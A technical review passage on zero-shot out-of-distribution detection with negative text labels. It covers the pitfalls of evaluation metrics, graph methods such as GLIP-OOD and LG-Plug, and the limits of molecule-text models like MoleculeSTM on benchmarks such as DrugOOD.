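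NegLabel has more trouble with artificially distorted images. In the same experiments, which used the larger ViT-H model and six other OOD sets, its FPR95 rose from 35.3% on ordinary ImageNet photographs to 54.9% on ImageNet-C, which adds blur, weather effects and other distortions. ClusterMine's FPR95 also rose, from 25.3% to 49.2%.

These tests don't measure whether a threshold set on photographs also works on other kinds of images. FPR95 uses a new threshold for each ID set, chosen to accept 95% of the sketches or 95% of the cartoons, but a user would normally set one threshold on ordinary photographs and keep it. Suppose a threshold of 0.9 accepts 95% of the photographs but only 70% of the sketches. The detector would reject 30% of the sketches of known classes. FPR95 would not show this, because it measures only the share of OOD images that pass a lower threshold, chosen to accept 95%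 of the sketches. A low FPR95 on sketches shows that the detector can separate them from unknown classes, but not that it would accept them at the threshold set on photographs.

The score is useful on sketches but unsuitable for detecting a change in appearance, because it depends only on how well the known names and the negative labels fit the image. If a camera fault gives every photograph a green tint and "dog" is still by far the best description of a dog, the score stays high. If the fault lowers all the cosines equally, the score does not change. Severe damage can lower the score by making the class hard to recognise, but a low score could then mean either that the class has changed or that the camera has. Detecting camera faults therefore requires a separate test.

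In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues used WaterBirds, a set of images of birds on land or water backgrounds, as the known images and similar backgrounds without birds as the unknown ones. NegLabel wrongly accepted 9.5% of the unknown images as known, and MCM accepted 14.5%. The score can thus detect that an object is missing from a familiar setting, provided that the remaining scene matches the negative labels better than the class names.

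### A threshold needs known examples, but not unknown ones

Setting the usual 95% threshold requires images known to be ID, but no OOD images and no class labels. A threshold set on 100 images would typically accept between 91% and 99% of future ID images, and one set on 1,000 images would typically accept about 94% to 96%. These ranges assume that future ID images resemble the sample.

A user with no ID images cannot simply copy a threshold from another task. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, the detector would accept an image with equal cosines to all texts if there were 1,000 known classes but reject it if there were ten. A threshold from one model may also not suit another, because their cosines can have different ranges.

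Besides the threshold, a user has to choose NegLabel's other settings, such as the number of negative labels, and *ClusterMine* argues that these need OOD images for validation. In Jiang and colleagues' own tests, the best number varied between OOD sets. A threshold can therefore accept the intended share of ID images even when the negative labels are unsuitable for rejecting OOD images.

AUROC does not describe performance at any particular threshold. NegLabel averages 94.2% on the usual test, but its error rates range from 1.9% to 43.6%. The ranking of two methods can also depend on the measure. With sketches as ID in *ClusterMine*, NegLabel had the higher AUROC, 93.1% compared with 92.5%, but at the 95% threshold it accepted 40.3% of the unknown images, compared with 30.9% for ClusterMine.

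AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on how common unknown images are, but the share of rejections that are correct does. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are unknown and the detector has NegLabel's average FPR95 of 25.4%. It rejects about 75 unknown images and 495 known ones, so only 13% of its rejections are correct.

The measures also don't show which known images the detector rejects. If the text encoder poorly represents the names of 50 out of 1,000 equally common classes, images from those classes could make up the entire 5% of known images that the threshold rejects. The detector would then reject every image from those classes and still have a good FPR95.

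### Checking the conditions for another kind of data

For data other than images, an encoder for that data replaces CLIP's image encoder. The user can check most of the conditions with labelled examples of the known classes.

| Requirement | What to check |
|---|---|
| Aligned encoders | Examples match their own class name better than other class names, and words far from the name in text seldom match them better. |
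| Nameable classes | Each class has a name or short description that the text encoder has learned to connect with such data. |
| A suitable vocabulary | The word list describes the kinds of unknown input that could occur, in terms that the encoder understands. |
| A nameable shift | An accurate description of an unknown input would differ from the descriptions of all the known classes. |

A user can test the detector by treating some known classes as unknown. The user removes their names from the ID list, selects the negative labels again and measures how many examples from the omitted classes the detector accepts at the 95% threshold. The omitted classes will often resemble the remaining ones, so this is closer to a near-OOD test than to a far-OOD test. If the detector fails, repeating the trial with the omitted names as negative labels can help find the cause. If the results improve greatly,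 the vocabulary is probably the cause, but if the detector still fails, the problem is more likely to be the encoders or the names themselves.

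## Graphs whose nodes carry text

Networks of documents are a natural place to try text-based scoring outside images, because every document already contains text. Researchers call these networks text-attributed graphs. In the Cora citation network, for example, the nodes are 2,708 machine-learning papers, each with its own text, and each of the 5,429 edges links a paper to one it cites.

Each paper in Cora belongs to one of seven topics, such as neural networks, genetic algorithms or reinforcement learning. If a user names three topics as known, an OOD detector has to find the papers on the other four. This is closer to a near-OOD test than to the usual ImageNet test, because all seven topics come from the same field.

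A paper's neighbours often reveal its topic, but Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* that combining a node with its neighbours can also hide what is new about it. Separate photographs don't have this problem because no edges connect them. Known and unknown nodes usually belong to the same graph, which gives the detector an advantage because it can read all the unlabelled test nodes before it scores any of them. Most research on detecting unknown nodes uses this transductive setting.

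### How GraphCLIP compares a node with a class name

*GraphCLIP* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) replaces CLIP's image encoder with an encoder for small pieces of a graph. CLIP could learn from captions on the web, but few graphs have captions, so Zhu, Shi and colleagues generated them. They sampled the neighbourhood of a node with random walks, converted the texts and edges into a markup format, and had the language model Qwen2-72B write a summary. The neighbourhoods came from five graphs of papers, products and social media, and the resulting pairs of neighbourhoods and summaries contain over 200 million tokens (words or parts of words).

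GraphCLIP learns to match graph neighbourhoods with text summaries, as CLIP learns to match images with captions. During training, the method makes small changes to the node vectors, chosen to make matching as hard as possible. These changes are meant to help the model work on new graphs. The text encoder, a version of SBERT, is not updated.

To classify a node in a new graph, GraphCLIP encodes the node's neighbourhood and compares it with one sentence per class, such as "This paper belongs to {class}". It picks the class with the highest cosine similarity, as CLIP does for an image.

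When given all the class names, GraphCLIP assigned the right topic to 67.3% of Cora papers and 70.2% of articles in Wiki-CS, a network of Wikipedia articles on computer science. SBERT, which uses only the node's own text, reached 54.4% and 48.2%. Much of this advantage came from training on summaries. When Zhu, Shi and colleagues trained GraphCLIP on each node's original text instead, accuracy fell to 58.9% on Cora and 60.0% on Wiki-CS.

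GraphCLIP has an easier starting point than CLIP because its graph encoder receives SBERT vectors of the nodes' texts, not raw measurements such as pixels. Nodes and class names therefore both start as text. The text encoder is fixed, so the distances between class names, including negative labels, come entirely from SBERT's training on text. These distances predict distances to nodes only if the graph encoder has learned to place its vectors accordingly.

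### Naming unknown classes from a sample of nodes

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *GLIP-OOD*, used GraphCLIP to detect nodes of unknown classes. They tested their method on four graphs, Cora, Wiki-CS, Citeseer and Ele-Computers. Citeseer contains 3,186 scientific papers in six areas. Ele-Computers contains 87,229 electronic products on Amazon, with edges between products that customers often buy or view together.

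When the names of the unknown classes are not available, GLIP-OOD generates substitutes in four steps:

1. It draws a random sample of unlabelled nodes, 80 from Cora and Citeseer and 120 from the two larger graphs.
2. It gives the language model GPT-4o-mini the ID names and the text of one node. The language model returns an ID name if one fits and otherwise makes up a new class name.
3. It takes a small random subset of the new names as pseudo-OOD labels. For Ele-Computers, the language model first merges the names into broader categories.
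4. It compares every node with the ID names and the pseudo-OOD labels.

GLIP-OOD uses the language model's answers for a small sample of nodes to get a vocabulary, which GraphCLIP applies to the whole graph. Having the language model judge every node would take more than 87,000 queries on Ele-Computers instead of 120, and its yes-or-no answers would provide no graded score for setting a threshold.

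Some of the prompts contain hints about the unknown classes. The prompt for Cora specifies a broad, common topic in machine learning, and the one for Ele-Computers specifies a common kind of electronic product. The prompt for Citeseer has no such hint. A user who writes prompts with such hints has to know roughly which field the unknown nodes come from.

Xu and colleagues also considered negated sentences, such as "This node does not belong to [ID class]", which would need neither a sample nor a language model. They report that these sentences underperformed, especially when unknown nodes were close to the known classes, but give no figures. The result is consistent with CLIPN, which had to train a second text encoder for CLIP to represent negation.

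### The score and its relation to NegLabel's

GLIP-OOD normalises a node's similarities to all the names and labels so that they sum to 1. If $p_k$ is the share of ID name $k$, the score is

$$S(v)=1-\sum_{k\in\mathrm{ID}}p_k .$$

A high score means that the node is probably OOD, whereas a high NegLabel score means ID. Apart from this reversal, the formula is NegLabel's without grouping, provided that the normalisation is a softmax. Xu and colleagues do not specify the normalisation further or give a temperature. The main difference is in the labels:

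| | NegLabel | GLIP-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | WordNet | A language model's names for sampled test nodes |
| Number of labels | 10,000 | A small subset of the names from 80 to 120 nodes |
| Relation to the ID classes | As distant as possible | Outside them, but usually in the same field |
| Groups | 100 | None |

GLIP-OOD's labels are better suited to near-OOD nodes, such as papers on reinforcement learning when "neural networks" is a known topic. But one bad label can distort the scores more, because the labels aren't split into groups that would limit its effect. For example, if GPT-4o-mini answers "machine learning" for some paper, that label describes every paper in Cora, including those on known topics. A paper on a known topic might then get shares of 0.45 for "neural networks", 0.05 for the other ID names and 0.50 for "machine learning", and its score of 0.50 would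 make it look doubtful.

Xu and colleagues tested three other scores with the true OOD names and concluded that GLIP-OOD is robust to the choice of score. However, two of the three always rank the nodes exactly as the original does. If $A$ is the total share of the ID names, the original score is the total share of the OOD names, $1-A$. The first two alternatives are the difference between these totals, $1-2A$, and their ratio, $(1-A)/A$, and both decrease as $A$ increases, just as $1-A$ does. The third score, the highest OOD share minus the highest ID share, can rank the nodes differently, and its AUROC was only 0.4 to 1.3 points lower than the original's.

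The equivalent scores should have given identical results, but their AUROC on Cora ranged from 88.1% to 88.8%. Rounding may explain the difference. If the normalisation pushes many shares extremely close to 0 or 1, a computer stores them as equal, and some formulas preserve small differences better than others.

### Results on four graphs

In each graph, three classes (four in Wiki-CS) were ID and the rest were OOD. The test used 500 ID and 500 OOD nodes. The table gives the AUROC averaged over five runs. SBERT and E5 are text encoders that use only the node's own text.

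| Method | Information about the classes | Cora | Citeseer | Ele-Computers | Wiki-CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | ID names | 73.8% | 68.2% | 60.5% | 66.2% |
| E5 | ID names | 78.7% | 70.4% | 52.9% | 70.7% |
| GLIP-OOD | ID names and generated labels | 75.7% | 79.6% | 72.7% | 82.0% |
| GNNSafe | Labelled ID nodes | 87.2% | 78.4% | 74.4% | 89.3% |
| SBERT | ID names and true OOD names | 85.1% | 86.6% | 77.1% | 88.1% |
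| GLIP-OOD | ID names and true OOD names | 88.1% | 87.5% | 87.4% | 92.8% |

GNNSafe, the main supervised method in the comparison, trains a classifier on labelled nodes and computes an energy from its outputs, which is low when the classifier strongly supports some known class. It then repeatedly mixes each node's energy $e_i$ with the average energy of its neighbours:

$$e_i^{\text{new}}=\alpha\,e_i+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal N(i)|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(i)}e_j .$$

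Here $\mathcal N(i)$ is the set of node $i$'s neighbours, and $\alpha$ controls how much of its own energy the node keeps.

Xu and colleagues claim that GLIP-OOD with generated labels performs comparably to supervised methods. The results support this on Citeseer and Ele-Computers. On Wiki-CS, GLIP-OOD scored about seven points below GNNSafe, and on Cora it did worse than all five supervised detectors in the study, including the simplest one.

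They also claim that GLIP-OOD outperforms language models that use only the ID names. On Cora, however, E5 reached 78.7%, three points more than GLIP-OOD, and 79.3% with a different scoring function. GLIP-OOD did better than every text encoder on the other three graphs, though its lead on Citeseer shrinks to two points if SBERT uses the energy score, with which SBERT reached 77.5%.

When given the true OOD names, GLIP-OOD had a higher AUROC than every supervised detector on all four graphs. On Cora, it led GNNSafe by only 0.9 points, and a single test with 1,000 nodes would have a standard error of about one point. GNNSafe had a larger area under the precision-recall curve on Cora, with 88.0% to GLIP-OOD's 85.4%. Unlike GLIP-OOD, GNNSafe does not get the OOD names.

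The supervised detectors needed little labelled data in this experiment. They trained on 20 nodes per ID class, or 60 to 80 in total, and used another 60 to 80 for validation, half of them from the unknown classes. GLIP-OOD saves users from labelling these nodes, but this is less work than the phrase "extensive labeled node data" suggests.

### Errors at a fixed detection rate

In this study, FPR95 is the share of known nodes that the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of unknown nodes, so its values cannot be compared with those for images.

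| Method | Cora | Citeseer | Ele-Computers | Wiki-CS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIP-OOD, generated labels | 72.3% | 92.5% | 60.3% | 64.2% |
| GNNSafe | 58.6% | 76.0% | 83.1% | 50.4% |
| GLIP-OOD, true OOD names | 41.8% | 55.8% | 48.4% | 34.8% |

On Citeseer, GLIP-OOD had a better AUROC than GNNSafe, but to catch 95% of the unknown papers it would have to reject 92.5% of the known ones (its FPR95). The class names may contribute to this high rate, because Citeseer has separate classes for "Agents", "Machine Learning" and "Artificial Intelligence", which overlap in ordinary usage. The order is reversed on Ele-Computers, where GLIP-OOD had a slightly lower AUROC than GNNSafe but a much better FPR95.

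Some of the text encoders' error rates are probably misleading. SBERT with ID names had an FPR95 of exactly 100% on Cora, although its AUROC was 73.8%. This would happen if more than 5% of the unknown nodes were tied at the most familiar score possible, since the detector could then detect 95% of the unknown nodes only by rejecting every node. When Xu and colleagues replaced the highest share with an entropy score, which uses all the shares, SBERT's FPR95 on Cora dropped to 59.2%, better than the 72.3% for GLIP-OOD with generated labels.

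### What the edges, the true names and the generated labels contribute

Comparing GLIP-OOD with SBERT shows roughly how much the graph helps, because GraphCLIP's text vectors also come from a version of SBERT. With the true OOD names, GLIP-OOD's AUROC exceeded SBERT's by 0.8 points on Citeseer, 3.0 on Cora, 4.7 on Wiki-CS and 10.3 on Ele-Computers. Except on Ele-Computers, each node's own text therefore already contains most of the information the detector needs.

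The differences between the graphs may be due to how many neighbours each node has and how much its text reveals. A Citeseer paper has fewer than three neighbours on average, so the graph adds little information. An Ele-Computers product has about 16, and its text is only a customer review, which may not mention what kind of product it is. Its neighbours are products that customers buy with it, and they can supply the missing information.

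The true names of the OOD classes make a larger difference than the edges. SBERT's AUROC rose by 11 to 22 points when it was given these names in addition to the ID names, although part of this gain may come from a change of score. Fort and colleagues found similarly large gains from the true names for CLIP on small images.

The contribution of the generated labels is much harder to determine. The natural comparison is GraphCLIP with the ID names alone, and Xu and colleagues do not report it. They describe this version and explain why it should be limited, but the additional results in their appendix cover only the text encoders. These are the AUROC values they report for the combinations on Cora:

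| Encoder | ID names only | With generated labels | With true OOD names |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 73.8% | Not reported | 85.1% |
| GraphCLIP | Not reported | 75.7% | 88.1% |

The improvement from 73.8% to 75.7% could come from the graph encoder, the labels or both. GraphCLIP might even do better on Cora without the generated labels. The same two results are missing for the other graphs, so the claim that generated labels significantly improve GraphCLIP's detection is untested.

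Generated labels gave a lower AUROC than the true names, by 7.8 points on Citeseer, 10.8 on Wiki-CS, 12.4 on Cora and 14.8 on Ele-Computers. The corresponding gap for NegLabel on the usual ImageNet test is only 2.7 points, but most of the unknown images in that test are far from the known classes.

As evidence that the generated labels are good, Xu and colleagues plot the text vectors for Ele-Computers and Wiki-CS. The generated labels lie outside the cluster of ID names and fairly close to the true OOD names. But Ele-Computers has the largest gap between generated and true names of the four graphs. Two texts can be close to each other without matching the same nodes. NegMining's comparison between words has the same weakness.

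Xu and colleagues did not test GraphCLIP with NegLabel's fixed word list, so their experiment does not show whether labels from the graph work better than ordinary words.

GLIP-OOD again did best in a repeat of the experiment with a different division into known and unknown classes. Its AUROC was 89.2% to 93.3%, but this test included only the version of GLIP-OOD that uses the true OOD names.

### Labels from the graph under test

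Xu and colleagues call GLIP-OOD fully zero-shot because it uses no labelled nodes. But like ANTS, it does not meet the strict definition, because its text labels come from unlabelled test inputs. Using the test graph is normal in this field, and the supervised methods have access to it too. However, GLIP-OOD's results do not show how well it would detect a new kind of node that joins the graph after the language model has generated the labels.

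The benchmark also makes unknown classes easy to find, since at least half of the classes in each graph are unknown. A class that makes up 5% of the nodes has a 98% chance of appearing in a random sample of 80 nodes. For a class that makes up 1%, the chance is 55%.

The language model's mistakes would matter more if only 1% of all nodes were unknown. A sample of 80 nodes would then contain 0.8 unknown nodes on average. If the language model wrongly judged 5% of the known nodes to be outside the ID classes, it would also produce about four labels from known nodes, so most of the pseudo-OOD labels would describe known classes. GLIP-OOD has an optional step that removes poor labels, but a user without labelled nodes would have to recognise them by reading the names.

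### Detectors that also train on the graph

Cai and colleagues survey 63 methods and describe only one, GLIP-OOD, as matching graphs with class descriptions. Other researchers also use language models to obtain examples of unknown classes, but then train a detector on labelled ID nodes.

LLMGuard (Cai et al., 2025) uses a language model to write the texts of artificial OOD nodes. Small models then predict which edges these nodes should have, so that the detector can learn from them as part of the graph.

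*LLM-Enhanced Energy Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text-Attributed Graphs* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces LECT, which reverses this order. LECT first connects each empty artificial node to a few random ID nodes. The language model then receives the labels of those neighbours, chooses a related class outside the ID set, and writes a suitable text. The chosen classes vary in how close they are to the known field. Training then pushes the energy of each artificial node above that of the ID nodes connected to it.

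*Both Topology and Text Matter* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between the two sources of OOD information. A language model given only the ID names is unlikely to describe a known class, but it may propose classes that do not occur in the graph. Names for nodes sampled from the graph are more realistic, but some of those nodes belong to known classes.

LG-Plug evaluates groups of nodes instead of single ones. It trains a graph encoder and a text encoder to give each node matching vectors, sorts the nodes into clusters and keeps those near the centre of each cluster. The language model assigns a few of these central nodes to known or new categories, given the categories it has already used for that cluster. LG-Plug takes OOD examples from a cluster only if none of the cluster's most frequent categories is a known class. An existing detector, such as GNNSafe, then trains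 on these examples.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues compared the methods on six graphs, and the table gives the averages. As in the image tests, FPR95 measures the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted, which here are nodes.

| Method | Source of OOD information | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNSafe | None | 58.3% | 85.7% |
| GRASP | None | 37.3% | 89.5% |
| GLIP-OOD | Names for sampled nodes | 57.5% | 84.9% |
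| LLMGuard | Artificial nodes based on the ID names | 50.8% | 84.5% |
| LG-Plug with GNNSafe | Clusters of nodes | 30.8% | 91.5% |
| LG-Plug with GRASP | Clusters of nodes | 24.5% | 93.9% |

GLIP-OOD's average was close to GNNSafe's, which supports the claim that GLIP-OOD can compete with some supervised detectors. But GRASP, which uses no language model, was far better than both. Like GNNSafe, GRASP spreads scores through the graph, but it also adds edges to known nodes to make the spreading more effective. On these graphs, using the edges well mattered more than having a language model supply OOD information.

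The comparison does not show which source of labels is better. LLMGuard had a lower FPR95 than GLIP-OOD on all six graphs, even though its artificial classes may be unrealistic. However, GLIP-OOD had a higher AUROC on four of the graphs, and LLMGuard has the advantage of training on labelled nodes.

GLIP-OOD's figures in this comparison need some caution. Its AUROC on Cora was 90.6%, higher than the 88.1% that Xu and colleagues reported even with the true OOD names, so the two experiments must differ in important ways. Zhu, Wu and colleagues do not say which version of GLIP-OOD they ran. When describing computing requirements, they mention GraphCLIP only for another method, so it is unclear how closely they reproduced the original. If they used GraphCLIP, its pretraining data included two of the six graphs, PubMed and ogbn-arxiv.

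LG-Plug's results also show that mistaken OOD examples can substantially worsen detection. Without the filter that keeps only the central nodes of each cluster, the FPR95 of LG-Plug with GNNSafe rose from 23.6% to 39.5% on Cora and from 21.4% to 44.2% on ogbn-arxiv. This suggests that GLIP-OOD might also improve if it accepted a new class name only when several similar nodes supported it. But the evidence is indirect, because LG-Plug trains on the selected nodes rather than using their class names as negative labels.

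LG-Plug spent less time on language processing, too. On Cora it took 70 seconds, compared with 295 for GLIP-OOD and 5,400 for LLMGuard.

### Changes in edges and wording

A node can be unusual without belonging to an unknown class. A hijacked social media account, for example, may keep its contacts but post texts that do not fit them. *Text Meets Topology* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces TextTopoOOD, a benchmark that includes such cases. Some of its tests swap texts between nodes or give nodes new edges, and others replace parts of the text with synonyms, antonyms or typing errors. The benchmark also tests unknown classes, which a language model selects to be either similar or dissimilar to the known ones.

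Negative labels suit only the tests with unknown classes. A paper on neural networks that suddenly cites papers on genetic algorithms is unusual because its edges do not fit its text. All the topics involved may be known, and no class name describes the problem. GLIP-OOD might measure a weaker match with the known names, but it has no label for the mismatch itself. Wang and colleagues point out that the experiments with GLIP-OOD covered only random divisions of classes into known and unknown.

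The TNT-OOD detector checks for mismatches between a node's text and its surroundings. It learns from known nodes how the two usually correspond. A small network then generates a separate transformation for each node, which should align text and surroundings well for known nodes and poorly for unusual ones. Like the other trained methods, TNT-OOD needs labelled ID nodes.

Changes in edges can be hard to detect even for methods designed for graphs. Cai and colleagues created artificial graphs without text and rewired some of the edges while keeping every node's features and number of neighbours the same. All eight detectors they tested had an AUROC between 48.9% and 51.5%, no better than chance.

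## Molecules

No published experiment appears to have applied NegLabel, or a similar score with negative labels, to molecules. Researchers have trained models that match molecules with text, but they test them mainly on finding the right description rather than on rejecting unknown compounds. Detectors for unusual molecules use only the chemical structure. GLIP-OOD, by Xu and colleagues, uses text to find unknown inputs in graphs, but each of its inputs is a node with its own text, whereas a molecule is a whole graph whose atoms carry no text.

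The evidence on negative labels in chemistry is therefore indirect. It concerns how well the models connect molecules with class names and whether unknown molecules differ from known ones in ways that words can describe.

### How models match molecules with text

*Multi-modal Molecule Structure-text Model for Text-based Retrieval and Editing* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2022) introduced MoleculeSTM, which works like CLIP but has a molecule encoder in place of the image encoder. The molecule encoder takes either a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, or a SMILES string, which represents the structure as a line of characters (benzene is c1ccccc1). The text encoder began as SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers.

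The training data came from PubChem, a public database of 112 million molecules. Only about 250,000 of these had a suitable description, which gave 281,000 molecule-description pairs. CLIP's training set had about 1,400 times as many pairs. Liu and colleagues partly compensated by starting with encoders already trained on molecules alone or text alone.

The descriptions cover very different things. The one for benzene mentions a colourless liquid with a sweet odour. The one for benzylpenicillin identifies it as a penicillin, gives the position of a side group, and lists its roles as an antibacterial drug and a drug allergen. In one version of the data, Liu and colleagues replaced the name at the start of each description with "This molecule". This removed the word "benzene" from benzene's description but left the class name "penicillin" in benzylpenicillin's.

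Most descriptions are also incomplete. Lee, Laghuvarapu and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Language Model is NOT All You Need*, found that 272,000 of 299,000 PubChem molecules had a description from only one source. They give the example of rivastigmine, a drug with descriptions from several sources. The US Food and Drug Administration's text explains that it blocks the enzyme cholinesterase, while the text from LiverTox, a drug database, concentrates on its use against Alzheimer's disease. A model given only one of these texts would have to learn the other fact from similar drugs.

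Incomplete descriptions also cause errors in training, because training treats every text in a batch except the molecule's own as wrong for that molecule. If a batch contains two antibacterial drugs, the description of one may be largely true of the other. *Retrieval-guided Twin Fusion with Similarity-aware Contrast for Molecule-Text Alignment* (Gu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the penalty for the texts of chemically similar molecules. This raised the share of molecules for which its model, RISEN, ranked the correct text first from 76.7% to 77.2%. The gain is small, so either these errors do little harm or the correction removes only a small part of them.

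### How well the models find the right text

Liu and colleagues tested MoleculeSTM on drugs from the DrugBank database. For each drug, the model had to choose the correct text from 20 options, so random guessing would be right 5% of the time. KV-PLM, an earlier model, learned from about 10,000 pairs and processes SMILES strings and text in a single language model. The MoleculeSTM figures are for the version that reads SMILES strings.

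| Type of text | KV-PLM | MoleculeSTM |
|---|---|---|
| General description | 40.1% | 91.1% |
| Effects on the body | 36.5% | 75.9% |
| ATC label | 30.3% | 46.1% |

ATC classifies drugs by the organ they act on and by their therapeutic and chemical properties. Its labels are the closest of the three to the short class names that NegLabel needs. MoleculeSTM did worst on them, even though about half of the ATC pairs involve molecules that were in the training data with a different text. In the other two tests, every molecule was new. For comparison, the best CLIP model of Radford and colleagues chose the right name from 1,000 ImageNet classes 76.2% of the time.

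Liu and colleagues suggest that the specialised terms in ATC are part of the problem, because the text encoder splits rare words into fragments. A larger vocabulary of chemical names would contain many more such terms.

Newer models are better at finding descriptions. Gu and colleagues list results for two tests in which the model ranks all the texts in the test set, and the table shows how often it ranked the correct text first.

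| Model | PCDes | PubChem324kV2 |
|---|---|---|
| KV-PLM | Not listed | 38.8% |
| MoleculeSTM | 39.5% | 45.8% |
| RISEN | 55.4% | 77.2% |

Gu and colleagues took the figures for the older models from another paper. Both tests also use full descriptions, so the improvement is only weak evidence of how the models would perform with short class names. Neither test includes a molecule whose correct text is missing, which is the situation an OOD detector has to recognise.

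*GIMLET* (2023) tests models on yes-or-no questions about a molecule, such as whether it activates a particular signalling pathway. To test MoMu, another model with separate encoders for molecules and text, the paper measures how well the molecule matches the question followed by each possible answer. These texts differ only in the answer, so the text encoder has to produce very different vectors for nearly identical wording. CLIP's text encoder does not do this for negation.

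The GIMLET model processes the molecule and the question together, without separate encoders. This may help it answer questions, but it suits NegLabel poorly because the model would have to run once for every pair of molecule and label.

### Shifts in scaffold, size and assay

Most tests of OOD detection for molecules use two benchmarks, DrugOOD and GOOD. *Can Molecular Foundation Models Know What They Don't Know?* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes both. DrugOOD takes measurements from ChEMBL, a database of biological experiments, and the task is to predict whether a molecule is active against a target. Its two parts, IC50 and EC50, use different measures of the concentration at which a molecule takes effect. The molecular data in GOOD include HIV (whether a molecule stops the virus from replicating), PCBA (the results of 128 biological tests) and ZINC (a value related to solubility).

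The benchmarks separate ID from OOD molecules in three ways:

- **Scaffold.** The scaffold is a molecule's core ring structure. DrugOOD uses the largest scaffolds for training and the smallest for testing.
- **Size.** DrugOOD trains on molecules with many atoms and tests on those with fewer.
- **Assay.** An assay is the experiment that produced a measurement. DrugOOD trains on assays with many measurements and tests on those with few. GOOD has no assay split.

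None of these splits introduces a new class. If the known classes are "active" and "inactive", every molecule belongs to one of them, even if its scaffold is new. These are covariate shifts, like a blurry photograph of a dog when "dog" is a known class. The benchmarks label such molecules OOD, although a detector using the NegLabel score should classify them as in-distribution.

A molecule can also change class while keeping its scaffold. He and colleagues mention activity cliffs, where a small change in structure causes a sharp loss of activity. If the scaffold stays the same, a detector of new scaffolds would miss the molecule.

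A user could try to name the scaffolds. This works for some, since "penicillin" refers to a particular ring system, but one of the DrugOOD training sets contains 21,519 molecules with 6,881 scaffolds, and few of these are likely to have common names. Text labels are even less suitable for size, because a program can count the atoms. The assay is not a property of the molecule, since two laboratories can test the same compound, and nobody can tell from its structure which laboratory made which measurement.

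Comparing a molecule with text may not reveal that its scaffold is new. *Advancing Molecular Graph-Text Pre-training via Fine-grained Alignment* (2024) presents FineMolTex, a model that matches whole molecules with descriptions and parts of molecules with words. The paper attributes the model's good results on new molecules to the familiar parts they probably contain. A molecule with a new scaffold may therefore still match a known description well if it contains a familiar group of atoms.

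*Optimizing OOD Detection in Molecular Graphs* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that suits negative labels better. A model trained to find drugs against Gram-negative bacteria may also receive drugs that work against Gram-positive bacteria, the other main group. "Active against Gram-positive bacteria" would be an obvious negative label, but some antibiotics work against both groups and would match it despite belonging to the known class. Shen and colleagues use this example only as motivation, and their experiments use the splits in DrugOOD and GOOD.

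### An illustration with penicillins

The similarities in the following example are invented, not computed by a model. Suppose the only known class is "penicillin". Benzylpenicillin belongs to it, but cefalexin, an antibiotic from the related cephalosporin group, and the hormone testosterone do not.

| Text | Benzylpenicillin | Cefalexin | Testosterone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "penicillin" (ID) | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
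| "steroid hormone" | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| "volatile solvent" | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| "cephalosporin" | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| "antibacterial drug" | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

With NegLabel's formula, a temperature of 0.01 and no grouping, the choice of negative labels determines which molecules the detector would accept:

| Negative labels | Benzylpenicillin | Cefalexin | Testosterone |
|---|---|---|---|
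| "steroid hormone" and "volatile solvent" | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | below 0.01 |
| The same, with "cephalosporin" | 0.99 | 0.02 | below 0.01 |
| The same, with "cephalosporin" and "antibacterial drug" | 0.27 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |

The distant labels are enough to reject testosterone but not cefalexin. Rejecting cefalexin requires a label such as "cephalosporin", which NegMining might leave out, just as it might leave out "wolf" when "dog" is a known class.

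The third row shows a problem that is probably more common with molecules than with photographs. "Antibacterial drug" is a correct description of benzylpenicillin, so it should not count as evidence against the known class. Molecules belong to many categories, based on structure, medical use and physical properties, and PubChem descriptions mix these. A general chemical vocabulary would therefore contain many labels that are true of known molecules.

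Some of these labels would be subcategories, such as "ampicillin", a particular penicillin. The filter in *NegRefine* is designed to remove such names, but not broader ones such as "antibacterial drug". A filter for molecules would therefore need to check whether a label could describe a known compound.

The vocabulary would also have to change. Most everyday nouns in WordNet, such as "tractor", don't describe molecules, so their similarity to a molecule would mean little. Chemical and medical terms are the obvious replacement, but MoleculeSTM's results with ATC labels suggest that the model represents many of these terms poorly.

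The example also shows how the benchmarks conflict with the aim of recognising named classes. Oxacillin is a penicillin with an additional ring in its side chain, so it has a different scaffold, which is usually defined as all the rings and the links between them. A scaffold benchmark could label it OOD if the training molecules lacked that scaffold. A detector based on the name "penicillin" should accept it, and the benchmark would then count this as an error.

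A direct test would need unknown molecules from classes that have names. Researchers could split a group of drug classes in half, use the names of one half as the known labels, and use drugs from the other half as the unknown inputs. They could then compare the results with those from MCM and those from using the true names of the unknown classes as negative labels.

### Training a detector on known and unknown molecules

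Existing detectors for DrugOOD and GOOD learn from the molecules themselves. He and colleagues developed Mole-PAIR, which adds a small neural network to an encoder already trained on a large collection of molecules. The encoder stays fixed and turns each molecule into 512 numbers. The added network converts these into a single score, $E$, which should be higher for OOD molecules.

Training compares an ID molecule, $x_{\mathrm{in}}$, with an OOD molecule, $x_{\mathrm{out}}$, and minimises

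$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[E(x_{\mathrm{out}})-E(x_{\mathrm{in}})]\bigr),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

With the standard setting of $\beta=0.1$, this loss is 0.31 if the OOD molecule scores 10 higher than the ID molecule and 1.31 if it scores 10 lower. Pairs in the wrong order have the most influence on training. AUROC also depends on the order of such pairs, so the method trains directly for the benchmark's metric.

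Mole-PAIR requires real examples of both ID and OOD molecules, but no class names or activity labels. He and colleagues trained it on 2,000 ID and 2,000 OOD molecules for each DrugOOD split, and on 5,000 of each for GOOD. They also prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the score ranks molecules in the best possible order. This guarantee applies only to OOD molecules like those used in training.

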